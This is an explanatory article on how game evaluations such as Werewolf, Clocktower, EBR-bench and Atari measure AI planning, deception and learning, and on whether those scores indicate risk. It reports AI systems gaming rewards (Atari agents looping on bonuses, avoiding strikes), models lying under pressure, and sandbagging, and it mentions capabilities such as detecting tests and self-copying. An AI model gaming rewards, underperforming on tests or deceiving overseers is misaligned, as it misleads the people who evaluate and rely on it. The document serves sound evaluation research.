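# What game-playing evaluations reveal about dangerous agentic capabilities

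## Game evaluations, dangerous capabilities and the argument that connects them

A game-playing evaluation is a test in which an AI system plays a game while researchers record its results or conduct. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has tested AI systems this way for years, first with Atari video games and later with the board game Go and the strategy game StarCraft II. Its Go and StarCraft programs specialized in those games. Most of the systems researchers now test this way are large language models, which are general-purpose models that learn mainly from text. Researchers are interested in the more general ability that good play seems to require. They don't need these models to play chess, since a dedicated engine such as Stockfish would beat every one of them, as Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* acknowledged in August 2025.

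Some of those abilities matter for safety, because an AI system that can plan far ahead or keep people deceived could do more damage than one that cannot. Game results are therefore used as evidence about risk. Google DeepMind added Werewolf to its public tests in February 2026, and *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) presented it partly as safety research. In Werewolf, a few players secretly belong to an opposing side and must talk their way out of suspicion. For *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, the podcaster Patel (2026) had models play a related game, Blood on the Clocktower, and took the results as evidence that they were skilled at conspiracy but limited in long-horizon strategy.

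*I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* (2026), by a developer who builds AI for governments, uses a strategy game to examine whether a model can hold a goal across hundreds of decisions, as governing requires. The agent was winning by the middle of the game but had missed the slow spread of French culture over about a hundred turns. On turn 305 it levelled Toulouse with two nuclear devices, but France still won. This could be read as evidence of poor attention over a long task or of a readiness to use nuclear weapons, though bombing Toulouse is a legal move in the game.

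### What happens in a game evaluation

Game evaluations test an agent, which is a model together with the software that lets it act over many steps. Unlike a chatbot, which answers prompts in a conversation, an agent acts on an environment and gets feedback from it. *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents* (Zhu, Zhu et al., 2025) lists games as one of six kinds of environment for testing agents, along with code, the web, operating systems, mobile devices and science.

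The harness is the software that connects the model to the game. It feeds the model the game state, stores its notes and carries out its moves. In chess, for example, the game program holds the true position, and the harness turns that position into text and builds a prompt around it. Kaggle, the Google-owned competition platform that hosts many of these tests, advises harness writers to include the rules, the current state, the moves so far, the side the model is playing and the exact format for its answer. The model replies, often after a good deal of written reasoning, and the harness extracts the move and checks that it is legal. If the move is legal, the game program updates the board and the opponent's turn begins. Otherwise, the harness usually sends the model an explanation and asks again.

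Harnesses differ at nearly all of these steps. Kaggle advises leaving the list of legal moves out of the prompt. Game Reasoning Arena's *Game Loop & Environment Design* includes the legal moves in the model's input each turn. With MOSAIC's *Chess LLM Worker*, the model can request the board or the legal moves before choosing a move, and if it keeps failing, the software plays a random legal move for it. The same model could therefore forfeit a game under one harness and play on to a respectable loss under another.

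*AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla et al., 2026) reports that 78% of Gemini-2.5-Flash's losses in a Kaggle chess competition came from illegal moves. The same model then wrote code to prevent such moves and revised it over a few rounds of feedback from the game. The finished code prevented every illegal move in 145 different games. Other failures come more from misunderstanding the format. In *TextArena*, a collection of text games (Guertler, Cheng et al., 2025), some reasoning models gave away their own cards or secret roles during play.

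Single-player games usually give a completion score, such as points earned or levels finished. Games with opponents give a win rate, which depends on who the opponents were. A rating puts results against different opponents on one scale. Each run also produces a transcript of moves, messages and sometimes reasoning, which researchers can check for behavior that the scores don't measure.

A single match is weak evidence of which model is better, because luck and seating affect the result. In Dark Hex, a board game with hidden moves, the side that moved first won 61.6% of 2,424 games between models. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Game Arena, the platform that Google DeepMind and Kaggle run, accounts for this by having each pair of models play twice from the same random starting conditions, with the seats swapped. By November 2026, the platform had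 recorded 147,015 matches among 39 models in ten different games.

### Reading an Elo rating

The most common rating is the Elo rating, which comes from chess. Only the gap between two players matters. If one player stands d points above another, the formula for the higher player's result is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as 1, a loss as 0 and a draw as half. In Patel's Clocktower ratings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stood 430 points above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its expected score against Opus is therefore 1/(1 + 10^(−430/400)), or about 0.92, which is equivalent to 92 wins in 100 games. In a game that allows draws, 84 wins and 16 draws would give the same score. The expected score is 50% for equally rated players, about 64% for a player with a 100-point lead, and about 91% for one with a 400-point lead.

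The formula is based on a simple model of competition named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry. Each player has a hidden strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. Elo points express those strengths on a logarithmic scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so a lead of 430 means odds of roughly twelve to one. To rate a group of models, researchers look for the strengths that best fit all the results at once.

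The zero point of a rating scale is arbitrary. Game Arena sets the weakest model at 0 in its tables for single games. *The Token Games* (2026), in which models set puzzles for one another, fixes one arbitrarily chosen model at 1000. A rating of 1400 is therefore meaningless unless the reader knows which pool it comes from. Testers can avoid this problem by adding opponents of known strength. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) tested each model against eight chess engines and tied the results to the rating scale of the chess site Lichess. The paper's own model, QUEEN, reached 2697 on that scale, more than 600 points above one of the general-purpose models tested, a gap that corresponds to an expected win rate of 97.4%.

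Without such an anchor, a large gap doesn't show that either player is strong, because one clumsy liar can still be 430 points above another.

A model's rating also depends on the game and the setup. In Game Arena's tables, Gemini 3.5 Flash is sixth of 39 models at chess and last of 28 at poker. When the platform re-ran eight models under an updated harness, their combined ratings across games rose by 20.6 to 101.3 points. The pool of opponents had also grown, so the harness may not account for all of the increase. But the fifteen models whose setup stayed the same rose or fell by no more than 27 points, and the platform holds their average fixed, so the new harness is the most likely reason for the larger gains. A gain of 101 points is enough to make a model a 64% favourite against an opponent it was previously even with.

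### Dangerous capabilities

A dangerous capability is an ability that could enable severe harm if a system used it, or if somebody made the system use it. The standard early source, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), covers harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or political disruption comparable to a war between states. It lists nine such capabilities. Some are plainly offensive, such as cyberattack, acquiring weapons, and persuasion and manipulation. Others would help a system escape control, such as telling whether it is being tested or spreading copies of itself.

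The list also includes deception and long-horizon planning, the two capabilities that researchers most often claim to test with games. Shevlane and colleagues define deception as the skills needed to deceive humans: making false statements believable, predicting how a lie will affect the person who hears it, and keeping track of what has to stay hidden. They define long-horizon planning as making plans with many interdependent steps and adapting them when obstacles or adversaries get in the way, and they add that this ability should carry over to new settings without much trial and error. A given game may not involve the human targets in the first definition or the unfamiliar settings in the second.

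Neither ability is harmful by itself, and a good project manager has the second. Shevlane and colleagues expected the worst scenarios to combine several capabilities, some of which a human accomplice could supply. They proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it was misaligned (pursuing goals its developers did not intend).

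Games had a small place in this programme from the start. Google DeepMind was then developing one called "Make-me-say", in which the model has to get an unsuspecting human to say a particular word. For weapons and cyberattacks, evaluators try to make their tests closer to the actual harm. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a fair picture of how they do this. Evaluators write enough scenarios to cover different weapons materials and attackers of different skill, and they recruit enough human participants for the results to be meaningful. A red team, people whose job is to attack the system, gets a version of the model that does not refuse harmful requests. The team may add software tools or train the model further on specialist material, as a real attacker might. The evaluators also look for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance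 on a test.

Much of that work is elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance through prompts, tools and the harness it runs in. Elicitation matters because these evaluations are meant to find the most a system can do. If an attacker could equip the model better than the evaluators did, the model's failure on a test is only weak evidence that it lacks the capability.

Capability in this sense is what a system can do when it tries, given suitable tools and prompting. Disposition is what it tends to do when it has several options. Shevlane and colleagues call this propensity and assign it to separate tests. In Werewolf, for example, the rules require a model that draws the werewolf role to lie, so lying well is evidence of capability. It doesn't show whether the same model has a disposition to lie, such as lying to a customer, unasked, to cover up its own mistake. A model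 that lies badly in the game might still lie to customers often and get caught.

Honesty and accuracy can change independently as models improve. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) recounts that many leading models lied under pressure on the MASK benchmark, which tests honesty separately from accuracy, even though their factual accuracy had gone up.

### The argument from a game score to risk

A game score can count as evidence of an ability only after someone decides which ability the game tests, usually by judging the game itself. Guertler and colleagues tag each of their games with up to five skills, such as bluffing or strategic planning, and average a model's scores over the games that share a tag. Plomecka and colleagues asked fifteen AI researchers to rate the Game Arena games from 0 to 5 on six kinds of demand. Chess got 4.93 for search and planning, and poker got 4.07 for social reasoning.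 A model that does well at poker then gets a higher mark for social reasoning, regardless of how it won.

Suppose a model wins most of its Clocktower games on the evil team, and someone concludes from this that its skill at deception adds to the risk of severe harm. That conclusion depends on four premises.

1. The score reflects the named ability. The model won because it deceived well, and would have won less if it had deceived badly. (Researchers discuss this under the heading of construct validity.)
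2. The ability belongs to the model and is not specific to this game or harness. It would survive a change of rules, or different software between the model and the board.
3. The model would show the ability outside games. Skill at fooling players who expect lies would go together with skill at fooling, say, an auditor who has no special reason to expect them.
4. Serious harm would depend on the ability. There is some route to harm on which skill at deception makes the difference, and on which nobody could easily supply it by other means.

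The same premises can be adapted to other abilities. For a long strategy game, the third premise would be that a model able to pursue a goal for 300 turns could also pursue one through days of real work. Evaluators measure the latter ability more directly with a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take skilled humans. All four premises concern capability, so concluding that a model would do harm unprompted also requires evidence about its disposition.

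The argument needs all four premises, so moderate doubts about each one add up. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole argument about a 41% chance of holding. That figure applies only to this argument from score to risk, and the model may still be dangerous for reasons unrelated to the game.

People also run the argument in reverse, taking a poor score as reassurance that a model lacks a dangerous capability. The second premise must then be that the weakness lies in the model and that a better harness would not have removed it. For example, 78% of Gemini-2.5-Flash's chess defeats ended on an illegal move, so its defeats are not a reliable measure of how badly it plans.

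## Construct validity: when a score measures the skill it names

Psychologists had to match scores to abilities long before anyone tested a language model. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl's "Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" (1955) is the classic treatment of the problem. It deals with qualities, such as anxiety, that no single outside measure can settle. An employer can check a typing test by watching people type, but a psychologist has no equivalent check for an anxiety test. The psychologist has to work out what anxious people should do differently, on the test and elsewhere, and see whether the scores fit.

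Psychologists call a quality such as planning or deception a construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats every capability of a language model as a construct. Construct validity is how well the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct.

In "Validity" (1989), the educational testing researcher Samuel Messick argued that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test itself. A poker win rate can be good evidence of skill at poker but poor evidence of skill at lying to people. Messick described two ways an interpretation can fail: the test may leave out an important part of the construct, or something outside the construct may affect the score. If a chess score is supposed to measure planning, the illegal moves that lost Gemini-2.5-Flash so many games are an example of the second problem.

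### Content, convergent, discriminant and predictive evidence

Content evidence shows whether a task covers the important parts of the construct. Poker covers only part of deception, because players bluff by betting and never have to word a lie or keep a false story straight for an hour. Werewolf requires both, so it is the better test of deception as Shevlane and colleagues defined it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) distinguishes content validity from face validity, which is only whether a test looks right at first sight. Games have high face validity. Anyone who watches a round of Werewolf can see that the players are lying, which makes it easy to accept "deception" as the name of the score without checking further.

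Convergent evidence comes from other tests of the same construct. Models that lie well in Werewolf should also lie well in Blood on the Clocktower, and if they don't, at least one of the two scores reflects something other than skill at lying. Discriminant evidence comes from tests of different constructs, which should agree with the score less closely. If Werewolf ranked models exactly as chess does, it would be hard to argue that Werewolf measured lying.

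A little arithmetic shows why one is not much use without the other. The simplest model of the situation, the latent factor model, treats each score as a hidden ability plus noise:

score on test j = λⱼ × ability + error

The number λⱼ, called a loading, is how strongly the test depends on the ability. If everything is on a standard scale and the errors are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Two hidden-role games that both load 0.8 on general ability will therefore correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, even if neither depends on skill at deception. That correlation alone isn't good evidence that the games test deception, because a chess score that also loads 0.8 on general ability would correlate with each of them at 0.64 too. If each hidden-role game also loaded 0.4 on a separate skill at deception, the two games would correlate with each other at 0.64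 + 0.16 = 0.80 but with chess at only 0.64. That gap supports calling them deception tests.

Predictive evidence links a score to behavior at a later time and in a different setting. A Werewolf score would have this support if the models that scored highest in March were the ones that most often misled an auditor in June. This kind of evidence takes the most work to collect, since somebody has to run the auditing study as well as the game. Correlations between games and other benchmarks are easier to collect, but a benchmark score, like a game score, isn't the outcome people are worried about.

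### How often benchmark designers check

Bean and colleagues reviewed language model benchmarks to find out how much of this evidence their designers collect. From 46,114 articles published in the proceedings of six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, they selected the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. They used GPT-4o mini, a small language model, to narrow these to 522. Twenty-nine experts then reviewed those by hand and kept 445. For each article, they recorded the ability the benchmark was meant to measure, the task, the scoring method and the claims based on the results.

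Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and the reviewers counted even a suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better. Most articles (78.2%) defined the ability they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About a third of the articles compared their results with another benchmark for a similar ability, which is the minimum needed for convergent evidence. When comparing models, 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

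These percentages are rough. When two reviewers coded the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample also covers language model benchmarks of every type and stops at 2024, before most of the game evaluations that people now cite. Still, some of the faults the reviewers describe also appear in games. About a fifth of the benchmarks required a specific output format, which can be difficult for a model to produce. Bean and colleagues recommend testing that skill separately and allowing retries, and many game harnesses already allow retries. They also recommend measuring the components of an ability separately, which is harder in a game. Winning at Clocktower requires understanding the rules, remembering who claimed what, and persuading other players, and a win is scored as a single number that doesn't separate these skills.

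Bean and colleagues' definition of a benchmark builds on "AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark" (2021), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues. The paper criticizes tests that researchers treat as measures of general ability. Its main examples are ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tasks. Any such collection is finite, and people choose its items for particular reasons. There is no list of everything in vision or language from which to draw a fair sample, so in Raji and colleagues' view, progress on the collection is not progress on vision or language in general.

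The same objection applies to a suite of games labeled "general intelligence". Adding more games doesn't answer it, because nobody can say what the full set would be. A suite may not have to sample everything, since if scores on very different games rise and fall together across models, the common factor does seem to be evidence of something general. But this correlation only establishes a common factor among the games and models that someone chose to include. The objection has much less force against a modest label like "learning a new card game from one's own notes", which a designer could hope to cover.

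### Rating the skills that each game requires

Game Arena's designers try to make the labels systematic. Plomecka and colleagues describe each of the platform's ten games by its rules, such as whether players can see everything, whether chance plays a part and whether players can talk. Researchers who were not authors of the paper rated the games on six skills: search and planning, tactical reasoning, spatial reasoning, reasoning under uncertainty, social reasoning, and language. They skipped games they didn't know, so some games had only three raters, and the median was 8.5 per game. Agreement among raters was about 0.75, where 1 is perfect.

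The ratings become weights in a profile of each model. For every game and opponent, the method takes the model's expected win rate, subtracts one half, and multiplies the result by the game's rating for a skill:

profile for a skill = average of (skill rating of the game × (expected win rate − 0.5))

A model with a 64% expected win rate against a chess opponent has a margin of 0.14. Chess has a planning rating of 4.93, so this adds 0.14 × 4.93, or about 0.69, to the model's planning total before averaging. The same margin at poker, which has a social rating of 4.07, adds about 0.57 to its social reasoning total. Plomecka and colleagues then rescale each skill so that the weakest model in the pool gets 0 and the strongest gets 1.

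This is more careful evidence about content than one designer's opinion, but it describes the games rather than the models that play them. Every win counts toward all six skills in some proportion, so a model that wins everywhere will score high on all six. Gemini 4 Carbon, the leader in November 2026, is at the upper end on every skill, but we can't tell from its profile whether it has six separate strengths or one broad one.

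Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly equal overall ratings in the first release, at 247.0 and 243.3. Opus rated higher on planning, tactics and spatial reasoning, and Sol on uncertainty, social reasoning and language. Sol won their poker matches 118 to 82, which is consistent with these ratings. But Sol also won their chess matches, even though chess has a planning rating close to the maximum. Opus rated higher on planning because it beat Sol at the other board games. A reader who took "planning" to be a single skill would have expected Opus to win at chess too.

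Plomecka and colleagues also report how much each model reasoned before moving. Opus produced 1.7 to 2.9 times as much reasoning text per turn as Sol in the board games Opus won, and Sol produced more than twice as much as Opus in poker and bargaining, which Sol won. Part of the apparent difference in skill may therefore come from how much each model reasoned. Giving both models the same reasoning budget would test whether each still does better at the same games.

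### EBR-bench: a board game as a test of learning

In July 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, launched a game benchmark meant to measure learning from practice. By late September it had revised its methods three times and published its reasons. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) points out that if a system can pick up new abilities as it works, tests before release may miss dangerous ones it acquires afterwards.

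The game is Earthborne Rangers, in which a player uses a deck of 24 cards to explore a wilderness, deal with creatures and obstacles, and pursue objectives. Epoch chose it largely to rule out other explanations for a low or high score. The game is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorized good strategy in training, and it is nearly all text on cards, so weak vision shouldn't matter much. The game is also long. An experienced person needs two to four hours for the segment Epoch uses, and mastering the game can take dozens of playthroughs.

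Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes the current design, in which a run has ten playthroughs. The first eight are practice, and the model is told that only the last two count. Its score is the number of objectives it completes in the better of those two, out of 21 that it has to discover. The model can keep a directory of notes, which matters because a run is far too long to fit in its context window. The harness periodically replaces older text with a summary, so specific lessons survive only if they are in the notes or the summary.

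The July version used ten or thirty playthroughs and averaged the score over the final fifth. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played thirty times without getting better. An expert human had scored 20. Newer models beat older ones from the same companies, but they were already better in their first games, and Epoch AI found no sign that the ability to learn had improved over the year.

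The raw score rose from one generation of models to the next while learning, by Epoch's reading, stayed at zero. As a measure of learning, the score lacked discriminant validity because it tracked the skill models already had before playing.

The flat curves were better evidence, since they compared each model with itself, but Epoch had only one to three runs per model at that stage, and its expert was a single experienced player looking back on a recent game. A model can also learn without its score rising. Epoch's examination of how the models played helps with this problem. In this game, damage removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. The expert lost about 0.6 cards per round to damage, and random play lost 3.5. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1, which left them roughly eight rounds a day against the expert's fifteen.

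The models didn't explore much either. There are 32 broad types of deck, and the best may be worth twice as many objectives as the worst. Depending on the model, half to all of the practice games used the same type. In one thirty-game run, Gemini 3.1 Pro ended games 21 to 24 as quickly as it could to reach the games that counted. A person who did that would also fail to improve, and an observer would probably blame their attitude to practice before their ability to learn.

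Epoch then tried handing over the lessons. With a strategy guide by an experienced player, models gained between 2 and 3.5 objectives. This is awkward for a simple reading of the flat curves. Even a model that had somehow written itself an equally good guide would have gained only a few points, because it couldn't carry out the advice well. The score depends on execution as well as learning, and a weak player has trouble showing what it has learned. (A later guide with step-by-step instructions had a larger effect, so some of the shortfall was in the guide.)

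A memory setting affected scores about as much as the guide did. In August, Epoch ran five models with two thresholds for compaction. With the lower threshold, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, nearly three objectives out of 21, and Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. The threshold isn't part of a model's ability to learn a board game. For a while, Epoch ran every model at both thresholds and kept the better result, which is a reasonable fix if the aim is to find what a model can do.

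### The human baseline and the banned card

Between mid-July and mid-August 2026, Epoch AI recruited 15 people from its benchmark creators' personal and professional networks and paid them $30 an hour, plus a bonus for high scores. Two dropped out, leaving 13. They played through a text interface that used the same game engine and gave the same information as the models' interface. Each person had ten playthroughs, and the last two counted. They could stop early if they named their scored games in advance. The best human score is 21 out of 21.

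Unlike the lone expert, the thirteen people in the baseline had varying experience and played under nearly the same conditions as the models, so their results show how well people do within the allotted practice. If none of them had improved, a flat curve for a model would have meant very little. The group is small, though, and because it was drawn from the benchmark designers' acquaintances, it probably has a larger share of keen board gamers than the general public.

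Then OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the scores jumped. Astra got a perfect score on over half of its attempts, according to Epoch AI's page *Benjamin Ou*, which summarizes one researcher's reports on the benchmark. It did so with one overpowered card that let a player bypass much of the game, including managing damage and travelling efficiently. Earlier models had used the card but had not exploited it as fully. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, credited Astra with "a creative way to break" the benchmark.

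In September Epoch banned the card and removed it from the game's reference materials. Epoch wanted the score to reflect a broad mix of strategy and tactics, but with the card in play a model could get full marks by finding "one weird trick". The top human player had also used it, and Epoch accepts that using the card is a legitimate way to play.

The ban is defensible for a reason besides Epoch's, because the perfect scores were poor evidence of learning even if the play was brilliant. Models can look up any card at any time. A model that noticed the card's strength by reading the card list before its first game would score the same 21 as one that worked it out in its eighth, but only the second would have learned from practice. There is still a fair case against the ban. Astra was told to discover how to score well, and it did. Spotting such a strong card is arguably what a good learner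 should do with eight practice games, and Epoch removed the opportunity after seeing which models had taken it.

However, the ban made it harder to compare models with humans. The thirteen people played while the card was legal, and their scores remain on the charts as reference lines for models that can no longer use it. A model that scores below the top human under the ban may not be a worse player. Comparisons with older models are safer, because Epoch reran several other strong models without the card and found no significant change in their scores. Epoch also plans to keep testing new models with the card allowed, as a separate experiment outside the leaderboard.

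### Separating learning from skill

Generality Labs, a benchmark auditor that Epoch AI hired, had already raised a more basic doubt when it reviewed the first version of the benchmark at the end of July 2026. Epoch AI quotes it as finding the game "extremely well constructed, rich and complex". But the auditor thought that the benchmark "may measure continual learning", meaning learning that builds up over time, and that it was weaker because it didn't bring out the models' best performance. Models left contradictions in their notes and filled them with anecdotes instead of strategy. The auditor suggested making the models reorganize their notes regularly, warning them before each compaction and giving them many more playthroughs.

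Epoch turned down most of this because it considers keeping good notes without being reminded part of the ability it wants to measure. The disagreement is over how to define the construct, "learning from practice." A messy notebook is a true sign of weak learning if the term means what a model does with a minimal harness, but a fault in the test if it means the most a model could learn with good support. For dangerous capabilities, where elicitation matters, the second definition is usually the relevant one. Epoch concedes that its benchmark probably doesn't measure this upper limit. It tried giving models more practice, in runs of 18 playthroughs, but dropped these runs in September because the extra games made little difference.

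The auditor had also suggested switching off notes or compaction to see what they contributed. Models compact several times in a single playthrough, so Epoch judged this impractical and cut the practice instead. In a separate short run, a model gets only two playthroughs and knows from the start that both count. Epoch then subtracts:

learning score = best of the last two games in a long run − best of two games in a short run

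The short and long runs each use the better of two games, so the luck this adds should largely cancel, as should the skill a model already has. A strong player with 14 objectives in both runs scores zero. ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar games, approaches the problem differently. It counts both the actions a model takes and the levels it completes, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains.

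This was the discriminant evidence that the July score had lacked, but it has limits. A model can still learn between the first and second games of the short run. Scores are also capped at 21, so a model that plays almost perfectly from the start has little room to show learning. And since September, Epoch's public charts have shown only the overall score, which combines learning with everything else, even though Epoch describes the benchmark as a test of learning. Epoch reserves the learning scores for internal analysis and occasional articles.

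Learning scores were around zero or negative at the time of the audit but had risen by October 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from ten playthroughs instead of two in one experimental setting, and other leading models gained two or three. Epoch also saw more capable models take better notes, which is a different kind of supporting evidence because it connects the higher scores to the process that is supposed to produce them.

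Epoch's larger claim, that learning a game is a reasonable stand-in for learning a job, is a prediction that can't be tested with these numbers alone. That would require giving the same models an unfamiliar job and checking whether those that improved most at Earthborne Rangers also improved most at the job.

The newest result goes further than October's. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou reports that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026, so the finding dates from that month at the earliest, and it overturns the July headline within about five months. It is unclear how these models could be the first when Opus 5.5 had already gained five objectives, but perhaps that gain was confined to its particular setting.

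The comparison with humans also needs care because Epoch AI calculated the two learning scores differently. A person can't forget the game and start again, so the human score is the difference between the first two and last two games of the same run. People knew that their early games wouldn't count. If they took those games less seriously, their improvement would look larger than it was, although Epoch read the transcripts and saw no one throwing games. But some of the thirteen players had played Earthborne Rangers before and had less to learn, which would lower the average human learning score.

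## General ability across a fixed set of games: the Arcade Learning Environment

EBR-bench tests a model on one board game, while the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) tests whether the same method can do well at dozens of different video games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues presented it in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) as a step towards general competence. It became the standard test for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward.

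The agent in most of this work is a neural network that learns the game by playing it. Its input is the screen a human player would see, which is 160 pixels wide and 210 high and changes 60 times a second. It responds with one of 18 actions, the nine joystick positions with or without the button. Its reward is the change in the game's score. Nobody tells it the rules or which shape on the screen it controls.

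Bellemare and colleagues wanted many games because a method can look general when its inventors have merely tuned it to a few problems. They wanted games designed by others so that researchers couldn't build tests to suit their own methods. They tuned their methods on five games and then ran them on 50 others, chosen mostly at random. One method, which tried to pick out objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the first five games but much worse on the rest.

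The researchers didn't tune their settings on the 50 games, but for each game, a new agent still played 5,000 times before its score counted.

### Scores relative to a human player

Points in one game aren't comparable with points in another, so researchers rescale them. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* gives the usual formula:

human-normalised score = 100% × (agent − random) / (human − random)

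Scores are normalized so that random play gets 0% and the reference human gets 100%, so they depend heavily on who that human is. Bellemare and colleagues used a beginner who had never played Atari games. In Asterix, the beginner averaged 620 points and random play averaged 288. An agent that repeated one fixed action for the whole game got 650, which is (650 − 288)/(620 − 288), or 109%, and therefore counts as superhuman on this scale. Later work mostly used a professional games tester.

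Averaging scores across games can also mislead. An agent that scores 40%, 40% and 3,000% on three games has a mean of about 1,027%, although it is well below the human at two of them. The median is 40%, which describes the typical game better. But an agent could score 0% on 28 of 57 games and still have an excellent median, because the median is the 29th score in order.

In 2015, DeepMind's DQN (deep Q-network) played 49 games at a level comparable to a professional games tester's, using the same algorithm and network design for each. Rainbow, which combined six improvements to DQN, later reached a median human-normalized score of 227%. In 2019, still no general algorithm had solved Montezuma's Revenge, a maze game in which the player must take many actions before earning any points.

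In 2020, Agent57 beat the human baseline on all 57 games of the standard set (*A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, 2021). *Atari-5* (Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter, 2022) reports a median human-normalized score of 1,975% for Agent57 and 2,041% for MuZero, which learns a model of each game and uses it to plan. Agent57 beat the baseline even on its worst game, which is better evidence of breadth than a high median, since a median reflects only typical performance.

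### Memorised moves, human baselines and overlapping games

The original console had no source of randomness, so the same sequence of button presses always produced the same game. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) showed in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* how much an agent could gain from this. Their program, the Brute, stores the sequences it has tried and replays the best one, with occasional random changes to search for improvements. It averaged 6,909 points in Asterix, against 3,501 for DQN. In an earlier evaluation, it had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

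Machado and colleagues' remedy was sticky actions, which give the console a 25% chance at each step of repeating the previous action instead of taking the new one. An agent that watches the screen can correct for this, but a memorised sequence soon stops matching the state of the game. The Brute's Asterix score fell to 308, close to what random play had earned in Bellemare and colleagues' tests, while DQN's fell only to 3,123. So, at least in the five games Machado and colleagues tried, DQN had learned to respond to what was happening on screen.

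Sticky actions don't expose every misleading score. Machado and colleagues warned that an agent can circle for small rewards and ignore the game's main goal, and Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) found agents doing this in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* In Bank Heist, the agent collected the same reappearing bonus until time ran out. In Bowling, it learned to avoid strikes. Its training capped each reward at one point, so knocking the pins down one by one earned more reward than knocking them all down at once. The fault lies more in the training than in the agent, but neither game's score reflects the skill a spectator would assume.

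"Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?" mainly criticizes the human baseline, which it describes as beginner level even though it came from a professional tester. On the usual scale, where the tester's score is 100%, the median world record is about 4,400%. With scores rescaled so that the record counts as 100%, the paper's best agent, an improved Rainbow, got a median of 3.1% and beat the record in four of 58 games.

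The later agents Agent57 and MuZero would look much better against the world records. MuZero's median of 2,041% is a little under half of the records' median. The comparison is rough because the record holders played for hours, while the agents' games usually stopped after 30 minutes. In Atlantis, for example, a good agent never dies, so its score is roughly proportional to the time allowed. A world record is the right baseline for claiming that no human plays better than an agent, but the tester's score is enough for claiming that an agent plays competently. Most of the disagreement comes from using "superhuman" for both claims.

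Aitchison and colleagues also questioned how many separate tests the 57 games provide. They collected published scores for 62 algorithms and searched for the small set of games that best predicted an algorithm's median score over the whole suite. Five games predicted it to within about 10%, and a single game, Name This Game, predicted it to within about 27%. Ten games accounted for 80% of the variation in scores on all 57, measured on a logarithmic scale. The two most closely correlated games were Alien and Ms. Pac-Man, which have nearly the same rules but different graphics.

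One conclusion is that counting 57 games overstates the evidence. The overlap may also reflect a common factor behind the scores, but the interpretation depends on what that factor is a property of.

Each data point is an algorithm that trained a new agent for each game, so the factor describes how well the algorithm learns, not how broadly any one trained agent can play.

The five games were also poor predictors of scores on games where rewards are rare, such as Montezuma's Revenge, which Bellemare and colleagues had singled out as seeming to need high-level planning. A strong result on the rest of the suite therefore provided the least evidence about planning, the ability that matters most for safety.

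### Small changes to a familiar game

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) distinguish an algorithm that can learn many tasks from a trained agent that copes when its own task changes. Both goals tend to be called "general". To test the second, they altered the console's memory while a game ran, mostly in ways that made the game easier. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, one change stops all the cars.

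In Pong, they made the opponent stand still after returning the ball. The opponent normally follows the ball up and down, so an agent can play very well by watching the opponent's paddle. Earlier work had found that agents relied on the paddle, and that hiding the opponent or changing its behavior made them play worse. Standard tools for showing which parts of the screen affect an agent's choices had not revealed the problem, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles.

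About 130 people each practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played a changed version for 15. Human scores rose on the changed version in 13 of the 15 games, while the agents' scores fell in most of them. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard agents, lost more than half of its score in 10 of the 15.

The comparison somewhat favors the people, who could learn during their 15 minutes with the new version while the agents could not. That is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since someone who knows how to cross a busy road needs no practice to cross an empty one. Even so, the paper's title overstates its results. Across a wider set of changes, IMPALA's average stayed above the human baseline because it had started so far ahead. Agents given a list of objects instead of raw pixels were also more robust. Color changes had little effect on them, though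 most gameplay changes still hurt their performance.

### Superhuman Go programs with a blind spot

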